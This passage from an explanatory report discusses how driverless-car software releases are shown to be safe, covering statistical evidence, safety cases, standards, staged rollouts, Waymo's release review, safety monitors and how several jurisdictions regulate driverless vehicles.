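At 95% and below, using the old record seems to increase the miles required, since a version assessed from scratch would need only 69 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two calculations start from different beliefs. An assessor who starts from scratch is already 90% sure that the new version meets the goal, while the joint calculation starts only from the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than another version.

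Extra miles on the old version help up to a point. With φ at 99%, about 93 million clean miles on the old version would remove the need for any on the new one. Beyond about 14 billion, the new version would need clean miles again, because such a long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and the worst-case prior pairs an almost perfect old version with a bad new one. The same mathematics applies when an operator takes unchanged software to a new city, though operators often change the software and the city at once.

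### What could justify that belief?

The most obvious evidence that a new release is safe is a run of successful earlier updates. If all *m* earlier updates were no worse than the versions they replaced, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) that the next one will be no worse either. Reaching 99% requires 98 such updates, which would take more than eight years at one a month. Each version also drives too little to show whether it causes more deaths than the one before. An operator could compare minor contacts or hard braking instead, but would then have to assume that an update that doesn't increase common failures doesn't increase rare ones either.

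The size of the change also matters, because engineers can predict the effects of editing a rule much better than those of retraining a network. After retraining, they can count negative flips, which are scenes that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If they find none in 300,000 independent scenes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 1 in 100,000 for scenes like those tested.

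This evidence supports the belief but doesn't produce a number such as 99%. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence, taken together, is enough.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a chain whose links include the software's specification, the behaviour of sensors and brakes, and assumptions about the people involved. Each link needs its own justification, and together the links must imply that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

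Jackson and colleagues compare this with trusting a skyscraper. Each design is unique and engineers can't test one until it falls, so they rely on calculations. The main drawback, Jackson and colleagues concede, is that confidence is then measured by how far the argument convinces experts, which lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing.

Waymo's top-level safety claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Its *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides hazards into architectural hazards, such as a failing computer, behavioural hazards, which arise from how the car drives, and operational hazards, which include mistakes by remote assistants.

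Three standards divide up the engineering work:

- **ISO 26262** covers malfunctions, in which electronics or software stop working as designed. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a position for it to happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. The most demanding of the resulting levels has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. In an empty car there is no driver to prevent anything.
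- **ISO 21448** covers hazards without a malfunction. The camera works, the network runs exactly as trained, and the car still misses a man carrying a ladder. Developers search for the conditions that trigger such errors and try to reduce both the dangerous situations they know about and the ones they don't.
- **UL 4600** covers the argument as a whole. Koopman led its drafting. It lists the subjects that a safety case must deal with, including maintenance and remote assistance, and requires an independent assessment and indicators that would reveal after release that a claim was wrong. It sets no maximum crash rate and no minimum mileage.

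The Austin school bus case shows which problems each standard covers. ISO 26262 would have covered a broken camera, and ISO 21448 would cover software that couldn't tell whether the bus's lights were flashing. The UL 4600 argument would cover whether a car should drive past a bus because one remote agent answered "No", since that depends on the whole system, including the people.

### One claim, from top to bottom

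Take the claim that a car stays out of closed freeway lanes. To be testable it needs a number, say fewer than one entry per 10 million freeway miles. A safety engineer might break it down like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car's map shows planned closures | Comparison of the map with closures on the road | Crews start early, move cones or close a lane without notice |
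| The car detects closures that the map lacks | Recorded and simulated closures | The test closures may be easier than real ones |
| The planner stays out even when another hazard presses | Simulated conflicts, such as a truck drifting across | Engineers chose the conflicts |
| A car that enters anyway notices and gets out safely | Test-track trials | The track has no workers or moving machinery |
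| The operator notices entries and reacts | Monitoring records | The car may not log an entry it didn't recognise |

In an invented example, a car passes a closure every 200 freeway miles, so the target allows one detection failure in 50,000 closures. Testing alone would need about 150,000 independent closures without an error to show that the car meets the target. An error-free test on 3,000 closures would support a claim of only one failure in 1,000, or one entry into a closure per 200,000 miles, which is 50 times the target rate.

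The map will catch most of what the cameras miss if the two fail independently. But when a road crew starts an hour early, both may fail together, because the closure isn't on the map yet and half the cones may still be on the truck.

Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If confidence in each of five sub-claims is 95%, confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%.

The weakest part of the argument is the unstated assumption that the table's five sub-claims cover everything that matters. A test collection built around cones and signs would contain nothing like the rolling roadblock on Interstate 280, so every row of the table could be true while the claim at the top was false.

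Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a link in the argument a defeater. To find more defeaters, Waymo has employees who did not develop the methods write the safety case that examines them, and another employee reviews it to guard against bias (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, 2025).

### How a release reaches the road

A release normally passes through regression tests, which repeat situations that earlier versions handled, then simulation, then driving with a specialist behind the wheel. It then goes to part of the driverless fleet, and finally to all of it. The early stages can cover millions of scenes, but only scenes that somebody has recorded or thought of. The later stages include situations nobody anticipated, but are limited by how many miles the cars can drive. The table assumes a driverless fleet that covers 4 million miles a week.

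| Stage | Miles | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 supervised cars for two weeks | 210,000 | One per 70,000 miles |
| 5% of the fleet for a week | 200,000 | One per 67,000 miles |
| 25% of the fleet for a week | 1 million | One per 330,000 miles |
| Whole fleet for a month | 17 million | One per 5.7 million miles |

Waymo's school-bus fault would probably have gone undetected in the small stages of a rollout, when few cars have the new release. It led to about one citation per 1.2 million miles, at a time when the fleet drove roughly 2 million miles a week. A week's trial on 5% of the cars would have had about an 8% chance of producing a citation. Staging is better at limiting harm than at detecting rare faults. A dangerous release would cause a twentieth as many injuries in a week on 5% of the fleet as in a week on the whole fleet.

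#### Waymo's release review

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (Favarò et al., 2025) gives the most detailed public account. According to the paper, the company repeats a readiness review with twelve criteria before releasing safety-relevant software, entering a new area or introducing a new vehicle.

Some of the checks concern crashes. Reviewers compare the release's predicted crash rate, at each level of severity, with an adjusted human benchmark and with earlier releases. The prediction combines real and simulated collisions and near misses. Reviewers also test how well the software avoids crashes that other road users start, and study encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately. For the worst crashes, they track how fast they are still discovering new dangerous scenarios. This rate serves the same purpose as the count of new kinds of failure in the long-tail calculations.

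Other criteria cover events that crash statistics leave out. Waymo sets targets for how often its cars stop improperly, get stranded or obey traffic law. Some of these targets are success rates per encounter. Engineers rate each serious bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, its root cause and its novelty. The remaining criteria include cybersecurity, hazard analysis and monitoring in the field.

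Favarò and colleagues say Waymo's reviewers use test data on the new version together with road data from older versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". The reviewers use judgement to decide how far the older data applies to the new version, a problem Zhao and colleagues address with a joint prior. The paper gives no numerical targets and no probability that a release is no worse than the previous version. Favarò and colleagues describe the final decision as a qualitative combination of criteria, none of which automatically outranks the rest, although a single event has blocked a release in the past.

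The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as no driving in dense fog, a cap on the fleet's miles, more miles allowed in one city than another, or a slower rollout.

Waymo then monitors whether the predictions hold. If they don't, it can suspend some or all of its service. It can also go back to the old software, but that brings back every fault the new release fixed.

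### Lowering risk without repairing the learned part

An operator can make a car safer without changing the network that makes the mistakes. The simplest way is to narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive itself, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway driving.

Some limits are easier to enforce than others. An engineer can check from the map that a car will never choose a route along Interstate 280. But a limit such as "no driving in dense fog" works only if the car, or someone watching the weather, recognises the fog in time, so it depends partly on the same sensors and software whose failures it is meant to guard against.

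A safety monitor is a separate system that checks each action the main software proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex flight controller runs alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. As long as the simple controller works and can override the other, engineers don't have to prove that the complex one is correct.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification, but even then the work is slow. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code and took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify. A perception network has no specification to check it against, because nobody can write down exactly which pixels make a pedestrian.

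This makes monitors harder to build for cars than for aircraft. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, intervene only in real danger, and prevent crashes across a wide range of conditions. They argue that an ordinary monitor can't do all three. Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so a simple monitor that brakes when 10% of the points ahead are close will brake for snow. It may also miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles is too complicated to verify.

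False alarms have to be extremely rare. A monitor that checks the path ten times a second makes about 14 million checks in 10,000 miles at 25 mph, so limiting needless stops to one in that distance means allowing only one false alarm in 14 million checks.

Jackson and colleagues propose a solution called certified control, in which the main software selects lidar points that show a clear path and passes them to the monitor. The sensor digitally signs the points so that the software can't substitute false ones. The monitor only has to check that the points are genuine, far enough away and close enough together to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. This check is easy even in a snowstorm, when finding such points is hard. The researchers tried the idea on a race car and formally verified the lidar check.

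Even a perfect monitor of this kind would have allowed many of the failures in the recall record. A closed lane is often empty, and so is the road beside a stopped school bus until a child steps out. In both cases, the lidar points would correctly show a clear path, and the car would drive where it should not. The monitor also depends on the sensor being accurate. Even when it detects a real obstacle, stopping on a freeway is not always safe.

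Keeping the same monitor from one release to the next gives some reason to think the new release is no worse. But as Zhao and colleagues note, retraining the driving software changes which mistakes the monitor has to catch. Suppose the old software made a mistake that would be deadly if uncaught once every million miles, and the monitor caught 99% of these mistakes, leaving one death per 100 million miles. The new software makes half as many such mistakes, but they are of a different kind, and the same monitor catches only 90% of them. That leaves one death per 20 million miles, five times as many as before.

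### Who checks the argument?

Outside review ranges from almost none before launch to formal approval.

| Authority | Check before driverless service | Standard of safety | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | None of how well the ADS drives | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | In force |
| California | DMV reviews the safety case and grants a permit | No unreasonable risk | Rules adopted April 2026, some parts phased in |
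| Britain | Government authorises the vehicle | At least a careful and competent human driver | Law since 2024, full system planned for late 2027 |
| UN regulation | A national authority approves the vehicle type | At least a competent and careful human driver | Expected in force in January 2027 |

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for parts such as brakes and lights. No federal standard sets how well an automated driving system must drive, and companies don't need federal approval to release new software. NHTSA can investigate after a release and order a recall, so federal oversight mostly begins once something has gone wrong.

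California requires more, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy. It needs a structured safety case and, for light vehicles, at least 50,000 miles of testing at each phase. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, so nearly all the assurance has to come from the safety case.

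The state also keeps some control after launch. Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues explain in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* that companies need a modified permit for various operational or technical changes. The DMV can impose targeted restrictions, and emergency officials can order a fleet to start leaving an area within two minutes, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The freeway ban of November 2026 shows the DMV is willing to act. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that at least 26 other states are less prescriptive.

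The Teamsters union sued in August 2026 to have the rules repealed, mainly because they allow driverless heavy trucks. The DMV issued the first truck-testing permits days later, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or, in certain cases, to withhold safety information. Most of the system depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and planned to bring in the full Act in the second half of 2027.

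On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for its first rules on fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, continuous monitoring and a data recorder. The draft rules rely more on these requirements and the safety case than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

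The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July. Under the legal notice, it takes effect only if no more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. With 62 members (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), 13 objections would stop it. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. The US, Canada and China approved the same rules under a separate agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

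The rules may soon change again. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would apply to events like the San Francisco blackout.

### Is "better than the average human" enough?

Many developers and regulators start from the idea that a driverless car should cause less harm than the human drivers it replaces. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that both the UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of driving as an example of an acceptable rate. US drivers in 2013 had about 2.7 deaths over the same number of hours, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. The review found it unclear how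 either regulation would address concerns beyond overall accident statistics.

Koopman, partly in work with the law professor William Widen, argues that those concerns can make a car unacceptable even if it is safe on average. One concern is that risk can shift from some people to others. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and a driverless fleet kills 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by half, but deaths among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, rise by 50%. Waymo's injury record shows no such shift so far, but its fleet has had too few fatal crashes to tell whether the same is true of deaths.

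Koopman also objects that a good average doesn't excuse careless driving. A person who passes a stopped school bus can't avoid a fine by showing that they have fewer crashes than their neighbours. On this view, a car that repeats an obvious and dangerous mistake is unacceptably unsafe until somebody fixes the mistake, even if the fleet is preventing injuries elsewhere.

The strongest argument for accepting a modest improvement is that waiting for a larger one could lead to more deaths. In a 2017 RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios. But this assumes that the cars are in fact 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show a 10% reduction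 in deaths, so a government following this policy would have to allow the cars before anyone could know whether they were that much safer.

Britain and the UN compare driverless cars with a careful and competent driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. If drunk or otherwise impaired drivers caused 30% of deaths while driving 1% of the miles, for example, the death rate for everyone else would be 29% below the average. But regulators can't check a fleet's crash rate directly against that of careful and competent drivers, because nobody records how many miles those drivers travel. Waymo's model of an attentive driver covers only emergency reactions.

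Favarò and colleagues call the choice between good averages and good behaviour in each event a "false choice", and Waymo's criteria cover both. That answers part of Koopman's objection, since a release can fail on traffic law even if its predicted crash rate is low. Favarò and colleagues also say that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks. Until then Waymo sets its own, and nobody outside the company can tell how many predicted illegal passes of a school bus would stop it from approving a release.
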